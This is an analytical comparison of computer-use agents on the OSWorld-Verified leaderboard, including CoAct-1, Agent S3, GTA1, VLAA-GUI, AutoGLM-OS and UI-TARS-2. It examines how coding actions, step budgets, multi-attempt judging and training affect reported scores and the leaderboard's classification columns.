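Fewer actions also mean fewer chances to go wrong. An agent that had a 98% chance of getting each click right and could not undo its mistakes would complete 40 clicks without an error about 45% of the time. A script can be wrong too, but the programmer can test and rerun it. Song and colleagues support this argument with data showing that CoAct-1 failed more often on tasks where it took more actions, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because a difficult task is likely to cause both more actions and more failures.

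The CoAct-1 paper also reports that the framework needed 10.15 steps on average, compared with 15.22 for GTA1 and 14.90 for UI-TARS, and attributes the saving to code. But the ablation suggests that code explains only a small part of the saving relative to GTA1. CoAct-1 averaged 11.20 steps without any code, so code accounts for about one of the five steps saved.

These average step counts are hard to compare because they cover only the tasks that each system solved. A weak agent can look efficient if it solves only short tasks. OpenAI's computer-use model averaged 6.14 steps, the fewest of the systems compared, but solved 31.40% of tasks. The ablation has the same problem, because the hybrid solved more tasks than the GUI-only version. If the extra tasks were long, comparing the averages would understate how many steps code saved on the rest.

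*CUA-Universe* (2026) uses a better method. It compares the same model with and without a command-line tool on 244 OSWorld tasks, and it calculates the steps saved only for tasks that the model solved both ways. However, the version with the tool also receives the location of the input file, which could save a few steps by itself. The 244 tasks exclude the operating-system and multi-application categories, so the results don't show whether code helps there.

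### Comparisons at a fixed step budget

On the leaderboard, a step in CoAct-1 is one interaction with the machine, which can be a single click or an entire script. The Orchestrator's planning rounds and the summaries don't count as steps. With 15 rounds of up to 25 actions each, the system could take up to 375 steps, but Song and colleagues found that it always stopped before 150.

This would seem to give CoAct-1 its largest advantage when steps are scarce. The verified results, in Yutori's copy, show the opposite:

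| System | Coding action | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoAct-1 | Yes | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | No | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% | not listed |
| GTA1 with o3 | Yes | not listed | 48.6% | 53.1% | not listed |
| Jedi-7B with o3 | No | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% | not listed |

CoAct-1 trails Jedi-7B, which has no coding action, by 2.6 points with 15 steps but leads it by almost nine with 100. Checking may be one reason for the deficit at 15 steps, since the GUI Operator can take several more steps after a one-step script to reopen the file and find the right place. The Orchestrator's prompt also doesn't mention an overall budget, so the system isn't prompted to skip these checks when only 15 steps are allowed.

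The results at 15 steps also show that the average of 10.15 steps is not very informative. CoAct-1 solves about a third fewer tasks with 15 steps than with 150, which suggests that a third of its successes take more than 15 steps. For the average to be so low, most of the others must take only two or three steps, presumably because a script completes nearly all of the task. Even then, the average is hard to reconcile with the 15-step results, and Song and colleagues may have counted steps differently when calculating it.

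Steps also differ in size for reasons other than code. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that generates several candidate actions at every step and has a judge model choose one. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes an agent that can combine compatible operations, such as a command followed by a wait, in one model turn. A shared limit of 100 steps is better than no limit, but it doesn't put such systems on equal terms. It would help if the leaderboard also listed the number of model calls each agent made, or the number of scripts it ran.

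### CoAct-1 among the agentic frameworks

CoAct-1 closely fits the official definition of an agentic framework. Xie and colleagues define the type as a workflow that organizes general and specialized models, and CoAct-1 combines two general models with one that the leaderboard lists separately as specialized. Jedi-7B with o3 and Agent S2.5 are also labeled agentic frameworks, but of the three, only CoAct-1 has a "Yes" under "Coding action" in the workbook.

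The leaderboard would also have classified the GUI-only version from the ablation as an agentic framework if Song and colleagues had entered it, because it still has an Orchestrator directing a GUI Operator. Its classification would differ from the full system's only in the coding column, even though their scores differ by ten points.

The leaderboard would classify the code-only version and the hybrid identically, as frameworks with a coding action, even though the code-only version can't click. The column records whether an agent has a coding action, but nothing in the workbook records whether it can also use the screen. This hasn't mattered much so far because the benchmark is meant for agents that use the screen.

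Song and colleagues treat GTA1 as a GUI agent and use it to show how many steps such agents need. Yang and colleagues also call it a GUI agent, and their examples of its actions are clicks, key presses and text input, although they take the full action space from an earlier system. But the leaderboard gives GTA1 a "Yes" for coding action. If that is right, one of the main "GUI" agents compared with CoAct-1 also had some way to run code, and comparing the two doesn't measure the value of that ability. Jedi-7B and Agent S2.5, which both have a "No", are safer comparisons.

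## Agent S3 and rival frameworks built on the same models

CoAct-1 has had a Programmer from the start, so its leaderboard entries can't show how the same framework would score without one. The Agent S series, from the company Simular, allows a closer comparison. Agent S2 and Agent S2.5, from July 2025, are marked "No" for coding action, while Agent S3, from October 2025, is marked "Yes". The leaderboard classifies all three as agentic frameworks. Simular also published the score of a version between Agent S2 and Agent S3, which helps separate the effect of code from other changes.

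### Agent S2 and its grounding experts

*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework with two levels of planning. A Manager divides the user's request into subgoals, and a Worker carries out the first subgoal one action at a time. Whenever the Worker finishes or fails a subgoal, the Manager looks at the screen again and rewrites the remaining subgoals.

The Worker describes where to click but doesn't calculate the position. That calculation is called grounding, and Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), who built the grounder Jedi-7B, consider it a critical bottleneck for computer-use agents. Agent S2 divides grounding among three "experts". The visual expert, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, turns a description of a button into coordinates. The textual expert uses character recognition to find the exact start and end of a phrase so that the agent can select it. The structural expert takes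 a list of spreadsheet cells and values and writes them into the sheet through UNO, a programming interface for LibreOffice.

The structural expert is hard to classify in the coding column. Like a script, it can fill a whole table in one action without using the mouse or keyboard, but it can't run a program, install software or rename a file. The leaderboard gives Agent S2 a "No" in this column. If the version XLANG Lab tested still had the structural expert, this suggests that a fixed function for editing cells doesn't count as a coding action.

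Agent S2 improved on its base model even without a general coding channel. On the original OSWorld with 50 steps, Agashe and colleagues report that Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.5%, compared with 26.0% for the same model in Anthropic's own computer-use setup.

### Agent S3's coding loop

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) removed Agent S2's Manager and added a coding agent.

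Without the Manager, Agent S3 has a single-level policy, π(a_t | I, o_t, h_t), which chooses each action a_t based on the instruction I, the current screenshot o_t and the history h_t. The agent keeps no fixed list of subgoals and can change its plan at any step. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that recent models can handle short plans without a separate planner, and that a planner sometimes does harm because its subgoals go out of date.

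At each step, this policy either produces a GUI action or calls the coding agent. Suppose a user wants to hide all the spreadsheet rows that contain "N/A", which is one of the tasks in the paper. The GUI agent can hand over the whole task, in which case its prompt requires it to pass on the user's exact words. The coding agent then works in rounds. In round k it receives

c_k = (I, o_t, F_1, …, F_(k−1)),

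where o_t is the screenshot from the moment of the call and each F is the feedback from an earlier round. The feedback consists of a status, a return code (a number that shows whether the program ended normally), the printed output and any error messages. The coding agent replies with Python or Bash code, which the harness runs on the virtual machine, or with DONE or FAIL. The loop is "bounded" because it ends after 20 rounds even if the coding agent has given neither of these replies.

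The coding agent is prompted to write a small piece of code in each round. For the "N/A" task, it might find the file in the first round, inspect the cells in the second, hide the rows in the third and check the result in the fourth. Variables don't carry over between rounds, so each piece must run on its own. The prompt also contains the administrator password, which makes this channel about as powerful as the one CoAct-1's Programmer uses.

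When the loop ends, a summarizer describes what the code did and lists what to check on the screen. The GUI agent receives this summary along with all the code and output. As in CoAct-1, it must then reopen the changed file and check the result on the screen before it declares the task done. These checks count as ordinary steps.

Unlike CoAct-1's Programmer, Agent S3's coding agent can see which file is open. Agent S3 also has no separate Orchestrator, so the agent that does the clicking decides when to use code. These differences don't affect their classification, since both are agentic frameworks with a coding action.

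### How much each change added

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the two changes one after the other, using GPT-5 and 100 steps:

| Version | Success rate | Model calls per task | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 73.6 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without the Manager | 57.9% | 41.4 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3 (no Manager, with coding agent) | 62.6% | 35.1 | 15 minutes |

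Removing the Manager added 9.1 points, about two thirds of the total improvement, although it gave the agent no new way to act on the computer. If Simular had entered the version with neither the Manager nor the coding agent, the leaderboard would presumably have classified it the same way as Agent S2. The coding agent added the other 4.7 points and is the only one of the two changes that appears in the leaderboard's columns.

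The 62.6% is an average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. The 4.7-point gain is about three times the standard deviation, so it is probably real even if the middle version had only one run.

Comparisons with Agent S2.5 give similar figures. Yang and colleagues' GTA1 paper lists Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 at 58.4%, 4.2 points below Agent S3. With o3, Agent S2.5 scores 56.0% on the leaderboard, 5.1 points below the 61.1% that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report for Agent S3. Agent S2.5 and Agent S3 may differ in more than the coding agent, but all three estimates are between four and just over five points, which is reassuring.

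The coding agent added 4.7 points to Agent S3's score, about half of the ten points that CoAct-1 gained from its Programmer. Agent S3 may have had less to gain, since it solved 57.9% of the tasks without the coding agent, while CoAct-1 solved 50.7% without the Programmer. Another possible reason is that Agent S2 could already write spreadsheet cells through its structural expert. If the middle version kept that function, the 4.7 points measure what general code adds to an agent that already has a narrower tool, which should be less than it adds to one that only clicks and types.

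The coding agent's 4.7-point gain might also depend on the order of the changes. Nobody seems to have tested the coding agent with the Manager still in place.

### Choosing among ten attempts

Agent S3's two highest entries, at 69.9% and 72.6%, come from having a judge pick one of ten attempts at each task, rather than from a better way of acting on the computer. With GPT-5, this raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. The 72.6% entry uses five attempts with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5.

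The judge must work out from the records which attempt succeeded, because it has no access to the benchmark's checking script. In Behavior Judge, the method of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, a model first goes through each attempt action by action, comparing a screenshot from before the action with one from three seconds after it and noting what changed. For clicks and other pointer actions, the model also gets a marker at the target and an enlarged view of the area, because agents often treat a missed click as successful. These notes, together with the first and last screenshots, form a "behavior narrative". A second model then reads all ten narratives and picks the best attempt in a single multiple-choice question.

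Comparing the attempts with each other seems to be essential. With the weaker GPT-5 Mini, single attempts succeeded 49.8% of the time on average. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues adapted an existing judge that scores each attempt separately, and choosing the attempt with the top score raised the success rate to only 50.4%. Behavior Judge reached 60.2% with the same number of attempts.

Part of the increase from 69.9% to 72.6% comes from using a stronger model. In a smaller test with four attempts per task, GPT-5 alone reached 66.5%, Opus 4.5 alone reached 69.9%, and two attempts from each reached 71.6%, only 1.7 points better than Opus 4.5 alone. With the mixture, at least one of the four attempts succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, compared with about 75% for either model alone, so the judge more often had a successful attempt to choose.

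With ten GPT-5 attempts per task, 159 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, and the judge picked a successful one in 78.4% of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inspected the remaining cases and concluded that the judge had often been right and the checking script too strict. They counted 12 real mistakes, four of which involved a failed handoff between the coding agent and the GUI agent.

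The "N/A" task was one of the four. In one attempt, the GUI agent confirmed that the coding agent had hidden the rows and finished. In another, it wrongly concluded that the code had failed and started again with the mouse. The judge chose the second attempt, apparently because its many visible actions produced a fuller narrative than a single call to the coding agent. Four mistakes in 159 tasks is not many, but a judge that relies on screenshots may undervalue work that doesn't appear on screen.

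Only the "Multi-rollout" column in the workbook distinguishes entries with one attempt from those with ten. Both have the same approach type, a "Yes" for coding action and a budget of 100 steps, though ten attempts can use up to 1,000 steps in total. One attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost about $7.20 per task, plus a smaller amount for describing and judging the attempts.

A system that makes ten attempts also needs ten copies of the computer in the same starting state. These are easy to set up on a benchmark, but a person's own desktop has no spare copies, and ten attempts at a task that involves sending an email could send it ten times. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that attempts can interfere with one another through email, cloud storage and shopping carts even when each attempt has its own virtual machine.

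Selection also works without a coding action. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of smartphone tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had to switch off the coding agent because the simulated phone couldn't run its programs. Choosing among three attempts still raised the success rate from 68.1% to 71.6%.

The multi-rollout column covers only selection among complete attempts. GTA1 is correctly marked "No" because it goes through each task only once, but it selects among eight possible actions at every step, and the column doesn't record that extra computation. Selecting single actions appears to help less than selecting among complete attempts. On the original OSWorld, Yang and colleagues report 45.2% with eight proposals per step and 43.4% with one.

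### GTA1's coding mark

GTA1 has a "Yes" for coding action in all three of its leaderboard rows, although its developers and the CoAct-1 paper both treat it as a GUI agent.

The GTA1 paper includes the full planner prompt for o3, which lists 13 permitted methods. The planner must reply with exactly one line of Python that calls one of these methods. Most of them click, drag, scroll, type, press keys or switch between programs, and none runs a script or a shell command.

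The most likely reason for the "Yes" is a method called `set_cell_values`, which writes numbers, text or formulas into any number of cells in an open spreadsheet. In the prompt for GPT-5, Yang and colleagues tell the planner to use it for every change to spreadsheet values or formulas. The method looks like the same function as Agent S2's structural expert, and they took their action space from Agent S2.

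But Agent S2 has a "No". If `set_cell_values` counts as a coding action, Agent S2 should also have a "Yes", and if it doesn't, GTA1 should apparently have a "No". The maintainers may have tested versions that differ from the systems in the papers, but neither the GTA1 paper nor the workbook explains the discrepancy.

Agent S3 can write any program and run it with administrator rights, while GTA1, as its paper describes it, can fill in spreadsheet cells. Both have a "Yes" in the column, so a "Yes" doesn't reliably mean that an agent has a shell.

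### Entries that share a base model

Many comparisons between frameworks are really comparisons between the models inside them, so the table below groups entries by their main model. All scores are from the leaderboard, with 100 steps and one attempt per task.

| Main model | No coding action | Coding action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | o3 alone 23.0%; Jedi-7B 51.0%; Agent S2.5 56.0% | GTA1 53.1% |
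| GPT-5 | no entry | Agent S3 62.6%; GTA1 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UiPath Screen Agent 67.1% | Agent S3 66.0%; HIPPO Agent 74.5%; VLAA-GUI 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 alone 72.1% | Pointer Agent 81.5% |

Among the o3 entries, Agent S2.5 has no coding action but still scored higher than GTA1. GTA1's small lead over Jedi-7B may come from GTA1's grounder. On OSWorld-G, which tests how well a model finds the right place on a screenshot, Yang and colleagues report 67.7% for the smaller GTA1 grounder and 63.8% for Jedi-7B.

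The planner's model makes a larger difference than the size of the grounder. Yang and colleagues tested GTA1 with two planners and two grounders:

| Grounder | o3 as planner | GPT-5 as planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| GTA1-32B | 55.4% | 63.4% |

Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added about eight points, and the larger grounder added just over two. The leaderboard's entry names omit the grounder's size. The score for "GTA1 w/ o3" is from the 7B version and the score for "GTA1 w/ GPT-5" is from the 32B version, so GPT-5 accounts for only part of the ten-point gap between them.

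The GPT-5 entries also show how a change of model can make a framework look better. PyPI's *gui agents*, the download page for Simular's software, presents Agent S3's 66% as an improvement on the 63.4% that GTA1 scored with GPT-5. But 66% matches Agent S3's score with Opus 4.5. With GPT-5, Agent S3 averaged 62.6%, slightly less than GTA1. GTA1's score is respectable if it really can't run scripts, though it also chose from eight proposals at every step.

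No GPT-5 entry at 100 steps is marked "No" for coding actions. At 50 steps, UiPath Screen Agent, which has no coding action, scored 53.6% with GPT-5, while OS-Symphony, which has one, scored 65.8%. This gap is not strong evidence that coding actions help, because UiPath's score at 50 steps rose to 64.4% when it switched to Opus 4.5, still without a coding action. UiPath may have improved its workflow in the three months between the two entries, but the new model probably accounts for much of the increase.

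### Four frameworks with Opus 4.5

Opus 4.5 has the most useful group of entries, because four frameworks used it and one of them, UiPath Screen Agent, had no coding action. UiPath scored 1.1 points higher than Agent S3, which is effectively a tie, since Agent S3's score is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points and UiPath's is from a single run. HIPPO Agent, from Lenovo, and VLAA-GUI, from a laboratory at UC Santa Cruz, scored well above both.

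*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the paper on VLAA-GUI, lists results by type of task. "Daily" covers Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird, "professional" covers VS Code and GIMP, and the last column covers tasks that use several applications.

| Framework | Coding action | Operating system | Office | Daily | Professional | Several applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
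| UiPath Screen Agent | No | 70.8% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 73.5% | 53.0% |
| Agent S3 | Yes | 75.0% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| HIPPO Agent | Yes | 87.5% | 74.3% | 69.3% | 95.9% | 64.3% |
| VLAA-GUI | Yes | 91.7% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 83.7% | 61.1% |

Code does not seem to be the main reason for the differences. Its advantage should show in the office tasks, where a script can change a whole spreadsheet at once, but UiPath is level with HIPPO there and only 1.4 points behind Agent S3. HIPPO solved about 27 more tasks than UiPath overall, and about 22 of these were in VS Code, in GIMP or in tasks that used several applications.

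Code could have helped HIPPO with some of those, since a script can change VS Code's settings directly. Yet Agent S3, which can also run scripts, scored 15 points below UiPath on the professional tasks. The results are more consistent on tasks with several applications, where all three frameworks with a coding action beat UiPath by 4 to 11 points. Even there, the frameworks differ in too many other ways to measure what code contributes.

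VLAA-GUI's Manager clicks, types and can call a coding agent, as in Agent S3, but it can't end a task on its own. Before it starts, it turns the request into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen. When it concludes it has met them all, a separate judge looks for evidence of each one and can make the Manager continue. In one task, the user wanted red slide numbers. The judge rejected the first attempt because the number was still grey, and the second because the Manager hadn't saved the file.

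A "Loop Breaker" also detects repeated failures. If the same action has no visible effect twice in a row, the Manager must try another method, such as a keyboard shortcut or the command line. If the Manager is still stuck, the Loop Breaker can direct it to call the coding agent. Some of the workflow's benefit may therefore depend on the coding action, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

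The Manager can also query a search agent for instructions on using a program. This agent is a Gemini model with web search, so the entry "VLAA-GUI w/ Opus 4.5" doesn't rely only on Opus 4.5. The leaderboard has no column for such outside help.

It doesn't have one for the grounder either. VLAA-GUI scored 74.9% with the grounder Seed 1.8 and 76.3% with MAI-UI, and the leaderboard lists the higher score. According to Han and colleagues, HIPPO also used MAI-UI, so 76.3% is the fairer figure to compare with HIPPO's 74.5%. The difference is less than two points between single runs, which is too small to rank the two frameworks with any confidence.

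UiPath and Agent S3 entered in December 2025, HIPPO in February 2026 and VLAA-GUI in April, so the later teams could learn from the earlier ones. Han and colleagues cite both Agent S3 and HIPPO as precedents for their coding agent. The leaderboard has no entry for Opus 4.5 by itself, so it can't show how much any of the four frameworks added to the model.

### Sonnet 4.6 with and without a framework

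Claude Sonnet 4.6 has its own entry, at 72.1%. Pointer Agent, a framework with a coding action, scored 81.5% with the same model, 9.4 points more. The gain may come from the coding action, the workflow or both, but the leaderboard can't be used to separate their effects because it has no entry for Pointer without code and none for Sonnet 4.6 alone with a coding action.

In tests by Han and colleagues, VLAA-GUI scored 71.7% with Sonnet 4.6 and 100 steps, slightly less than the leaderboard's figure for the model alone. Two agentic frameworks with a coding action and the same main model therefore scored ten points apart.

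Han and colleagues object that the 72.1% is not a proper control. Anthropic's entry used the company's own computer-use tools and a method of cropping the screen to locate elements, neither of which VLAA-GUI had. The objection is reasonable and applies equally to Pointer's lead. A "general model" entry still has a harness, and the model's developer may well know best how to build it.

For a fairer comparison, Han and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in their own harness with only the coding agent and the grounder. This version scored 69.2%, so the completion checks, the Loop Breaker and the search agent together added 2.5 points. When they removed these three parts one at a time with Sonnet 4.6, the score fell by 2.9 points without the completion checks, 1.6 points without the search agent and almost nothing without the Loop Breaker. With Gemini 3 Flash and 50 steps, the completion checks lowered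 the score by 2.9 points. Most of these effects are too small for single runs to establish firmly.

Han and colleagues then added the same three parts to CoAct-1, running it with newer models on a fixed set of 60 tasks. The success rate rose from 65.1% to 70.3%, or by about three tasks, which is weak evidence that the parts would help other frameworks. All of these tests kept the coding agent in place both before and after the change, so they measure parts of the workflow and not the value of code. The published tests of CoAct-1 and Agent S3 do measure the value of code, because they compare versions with and without a coding agent.

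## AutoGLM-OS and UI-TARS-2: single models trained to use code as well as the screen

A single model can combine code with clicking, whereas the CoAct-1 and Agent S3 frameworks leave coding to a separate agent. In AutoGLM-OS, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), one model with nine billion parameters chooses every click and every function call. The leaderboard lists it as a specialized model with a coding action. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 is also a single model that learned to use both code and the screen, but its leaderboard entry has a "No" for coding action.

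### Building the functions

In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained AutoGLM-OS. They argue that imitating human clicks is an awkward way for a model to work, because graphical interfaces are designed for people. Controlling a program through code is more efficient, but someone has to write the code for each application, and security restrictions can get in the way. They therefore gave the model both mouse and keyboard actions and application programming interfaces (APIs), which here are Python functions that read or change something in a program directly.

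A language model wrote these functions with little human help. A user supplies some example tasks for an application. The language model identifies the operations these tasks require and defines new functions for any that the existing functions don't cover. It then writes the code, along with tests that check whether each function runs without errors and gives the right results for a range of inputs. If a function fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again. Lai and colleagues allowed only general-purpose functions, so that the agent would have fewer to learn.

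The result was 103 functions for six applications: 27 for the spreadsheet program Calc, 22 for slides, 19 for text documents, 12 each for VS Code and VLC, and 11 for Chrome. GIMP, Thunderbird and the operating system have none. By OSWorld's task counts, 203 of the 268 single-application tasks use one of the six applications with functions.

### One function call per step

At each step, the harness detects the active application and shows the model only the functions for that application. The action space therefore changes during a task:

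A(p) = A_GUI ∪ A_API(p),

where p is the program in the active window. A_GUI contains ten basic actions, such as clicking, typing, opening an application and ending the task. A_API(p) contains 27 functions when p is Calc and none when p is GIMP. In one failed attempt, the agent had to switch GIMP from a dark theme to a light one. It clicked the Preferences entry twice without success, tried a keyboard shortcut and gave up. In GIMP, AutoGLM-OS is effectively a GUI-only agent.

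The model writes out its reasoning and then a single line of Python, which must call one of the listed functions. The prompt forbids it from inventing others, so it can't write its own scripts as CoAct-1's Programmer does. This makes some jobs slow. In one example, a user wants a new sheet with total sales for each month. The agent takes 14 steps, including six that each enter one month's formula, whereas a script could fill the whole column at once.

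AutoGLM-OS can also use a shell, but only through the screen. One of its basic actions can open the terminal, and the prompt includes the administrator password. In another example, the agent opens the terminal, types a command to record system activity, installs the package the command needs, and types the command again. These are ordinary GUI actions, so the "Yes" for coding action presumably refers to the 103 functions.

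If so, fixed functions are enough for a "Yes", even if the agent can't run its own scripts. That would make GTA1's "Yes" easier to explain, but Agent S2's "No" harder.

The "specialized model" label fits better, since AutoGLM-OS supplies the coordinates for each click itself. The prompt calls the set of basic actions "a grounding agent", but this is a Python class, not a second model. The leaderboard calls AutoGLM-OS specialized even though it started from general models. This weakens one explanation for EvoCUA's classification as a general model, which is that it inherited the label from the general model it started from.

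### Learning when to click and when to call a function

Training began with imitation. Lai and colleagues assembled about 8,000 tasks with scripts to check the results, and had several closed-source models attempt each task. For tasks where only some attempts succeeded, they fine-tuned their own model on the collected attempts and used it to generate more. For tasks where every attempt failed, they tried again with a pool of strong models, picking one at random for each action, hoping to combine the models' different strengths. The successful attempts provided about 180,000 steps for AutoGLM-OS to imitate.

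The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task 16 times. Every correctly formatted action in a successful attempt earns a reward of 1. Actions in failed attempts earn 0, as do badly formatted ones. The training algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then calculates an "advantage" for each action:

Adv_(i,j) = (r_(i,j) − mean(R)) / std(R).

Here r_(i,j) is the reward for action j in attempt i, and R is the set of rewards for all actions in all 16 attempts at the task. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of the 16 attempts succeed, all attempts are equally long and every action has the right format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each action in a successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each action in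 a failed one has −0.58. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, the rewards don't differ, so training on them doesn't favor any action over another.

The formula doesn't favour functions over clicks, so the model learns to use whichever tends to lead to success in a given situation. The formula is crude, because it rewards a pointless click in a successful attempt as much as the decisive action. This may help explain another of the examples, in which the agent converts a document to lowercase with one function call and then takes seven more steps in the menus, apparently doing the same thing again.

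After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning, progress stalled. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen, so it was trying few new solutions. Lai and colleagues responded with a method they call Entropulse. They fine-tuned the model on a random selection of successful attempts from throughout the first phase, then resumed reinforcement learning for another 180 rounds. Different versions of the model had produced these attempts, so they contained a variety of solutions, and the model's choices became more varied again.

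Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, was trained in the same stages to measure the effect of each. Its OSWorld score rose from 15.2% before training to 31.9% after imitation, 42.0% after the first phase of reinforcement learning and 45.8% after the second. The extra fine-tuning between the two phases left the score almost unchanged, at 41.5%, so its benefit was to help the model learn more in the second phase.

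### What the functions add

Lai and colleagues compared action spaces only with GPT-4o, a general model that they had not trained. These are its OSWorld scores:

| Type of task | GUI only | GUI and functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | 41.7% | 52.6% |
| Office | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| Daily | 12.3% | 25.7% |
| Professional | 14.3% | 41.6% |
| Several applications | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| All | 11.2% | 26.2% |

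The functions added 15 points overall, more than the ten that CoAct-1 gained from its Programmer. The gains were largest in the office and professional categories. Since GIMP has no functions, most of the professional gain presumably came from VS Code. The operating system has no functions either, and although its score also rose, the rise amounts to only two or three tasks.

This is good evidence that the functions help a model that is bad at clicking. GPT-4o solved only about one task in nine through the screen, so it had a lot to gain from any other way of doing the tasks. Nobody has published a version of AutoGLM-OS trained without the functions, so the size of its gain is unknown.

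In a different test, Lai and colleagues gave every model the same functions and compared them on OfficeWorld, a set of 180 office tasks the team had built. AutoGLM-OS completed 43.3% of the tasks, compared with 33.9% for o3 and 24.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Training therefore seems to matter a good deal even when the functions are the same. However, AutoGLM-OS may have had an advantage because the same team designed the functions, the training tasks and the test.

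### The claim about steps

These are the verified scores of AutoGLM-OS in Yutori's copy of the leaderboard:

| Entry | Accessibility tree | Coding action | 15 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Yes | Yes | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| September 2025 | No | Yes | 46.9% | 48.0% |

Lai and colleagues also claim that AutoGLM-OS needs at most a third as many steps as the strongest baselines, but they don't name the baselines or report any step counts. They may be comparing step budgets. The best rival with an OSWorld-Verified score in their results is Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 45.8% with a budget of 50 steps. Both AutoGLM-OS entries scored higher with a budget of 15, slightly less than a third of 50.

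If that is the basis, the claim is about the number of steps allowed rather than taken, and it depends on which rivals they included. Their results omit Jedi-7B with o3, Agent S2.5 and CoAct-1, which had all scored above 50% with 50 steps before AutoGLM-OS entered the leaderboard. AutoGLM-OS scores lower than all three with either 15 or 50 steps.

Still, AutoGLM-OS does unusually well with few steps. In August 2025 it had the highest 15-step score on the leaderboard, and a year later only one entry, GBOX Agent, had scored higher. Raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps adds about one point to its score, compared with 15 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost 17 for CoAct-1.

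The functions probably contribute to this, but training may matter as much. Lai and colleagues capped training attempts at 30 steps. The conference version of the paper, *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), renames the model GLM-ComputerRL-9B and includes a graph showing that the average attempt during reinforcement learning took roughly eight to ten steps. A model that has learned to finish this quickly gains little from being allowed 50 steps. GBOX Agent scored 64.2% with 15 steps and has a "No" for coding action, so an agent can score highly in few steps without a coding action.

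### From the accessibility tree to screenshots

The two AutoGLM-OS entries almost certainly use different models, although they have similar names and the same approach type. Lai and colleagues trained one version from GLM-4-9B-0414, which reads only text, and another from GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also accepts images. They report OSWorld-Verified scores of 47.3% for the text version and 48.0% for the image version, which exactly match the 50-step scores of the August and September entries.

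The marks for the accessibility tree fit this explanation. The text version can't process a screenshot, so the harness gives it the tree. The harness gives the image version a screenshot, reduced to 1280 by 720 pixels, instead of the tree. The code repository, THUDM's *ComputerRL*, has separate scripts for the two versions.

The agent's observations therefore changed between August and September, while its action space apparently stayed the same. In August the agent had the tree instead of screenshots, though a reader could easily take the "Yes" to mean it had both. The scores differ by 0.7 points, or two to three tasks, which is too little to conclude that either kind of input is better. The base models also differ, so even a larger gap would not have isolated the effect of the tree.

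The September agent is marked "No" for the accessibility tree, but it receives more than a screenshot. The harness adds a list of open windows, information about the active application and the result of the last action. In the monthly sales example, one step calls a function to get the sales data, which the model presumably then receives as text. Coding actions can therefore give an agent another way to read the computer as well as to change it, and the leaderboard has no separate column for this.

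### UI-TARS-2 and its terminal

AutoGLM-OS can only call functions that exist before the task begins. UI-TARS-2 learned to use a more powerful set of actions, which the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) calls "SDK functions". These run terminal commands and call external tools, and the model can use them alongside clicks and keystrokes. ByteDance added them because it considers mouse and keyboard actions a poor fit for work such as data processing and software development. In its training environment, the model can download a file through the browser and then process it with a shell command.

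ByteDance started from its general model Seed 1.6, which has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. After some shared training, it used reinforcement learning to produce several specialized versions, including ones for browsing, games and SDK functions. Training one model on everything at once would have been unstable and expensive, so ByteDance combined the versions by taking a weighted average of their parameters:

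θ_merged = Σ_k α_k θ_k, with Σ_k α_k = 1 and every α_k ≥ 0.

Here θ_k is the set of parameters of version k, and α_k is its weight. The result is one model, with no planner or separate coding agent. ByteDance reports that it performs almost as well in each area as the best specialized version.

The technical report distinguishes results that used the SDK functions from results that didn't:

| Benchmark | GUI only | With SDK functions |
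| --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 47.5% | not reported |
| BrowseComp, English | 7.0% | 29.6% |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 32.1% | 50.5% |
| Terminal Bench | not reported | 45.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | not reported | 68.7% |

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Terminal Bench whether it can complete command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified whether it can fix problems in real software projects.

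A dagger marks every result that relied on the SDK functions. The OSWorld score has no dagger, so the model apparently worked only through the screen. One sentence in the technical report contradicts this by including OSWorld in a list of benchmarks where UI-TARS-2 could use either kind of action. The dagger is better evidence because it applies to individual results and even distinguishes two scores on the same benchmark. The general sentence may only describe what was possible across the whole set.

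The leaderboard entry UI-TARS-2-2509 is from October 2025 and scored 53.1% with 100 steps. It is marked "No" for both the accessibility tree and coding action, which is consistent with a run that used only GUI actions. The technical report doesn't include this result, so the leaderboard's marks are the main evidence of which actions the run used. Reading the verified run's trajectory would be the best way to check.

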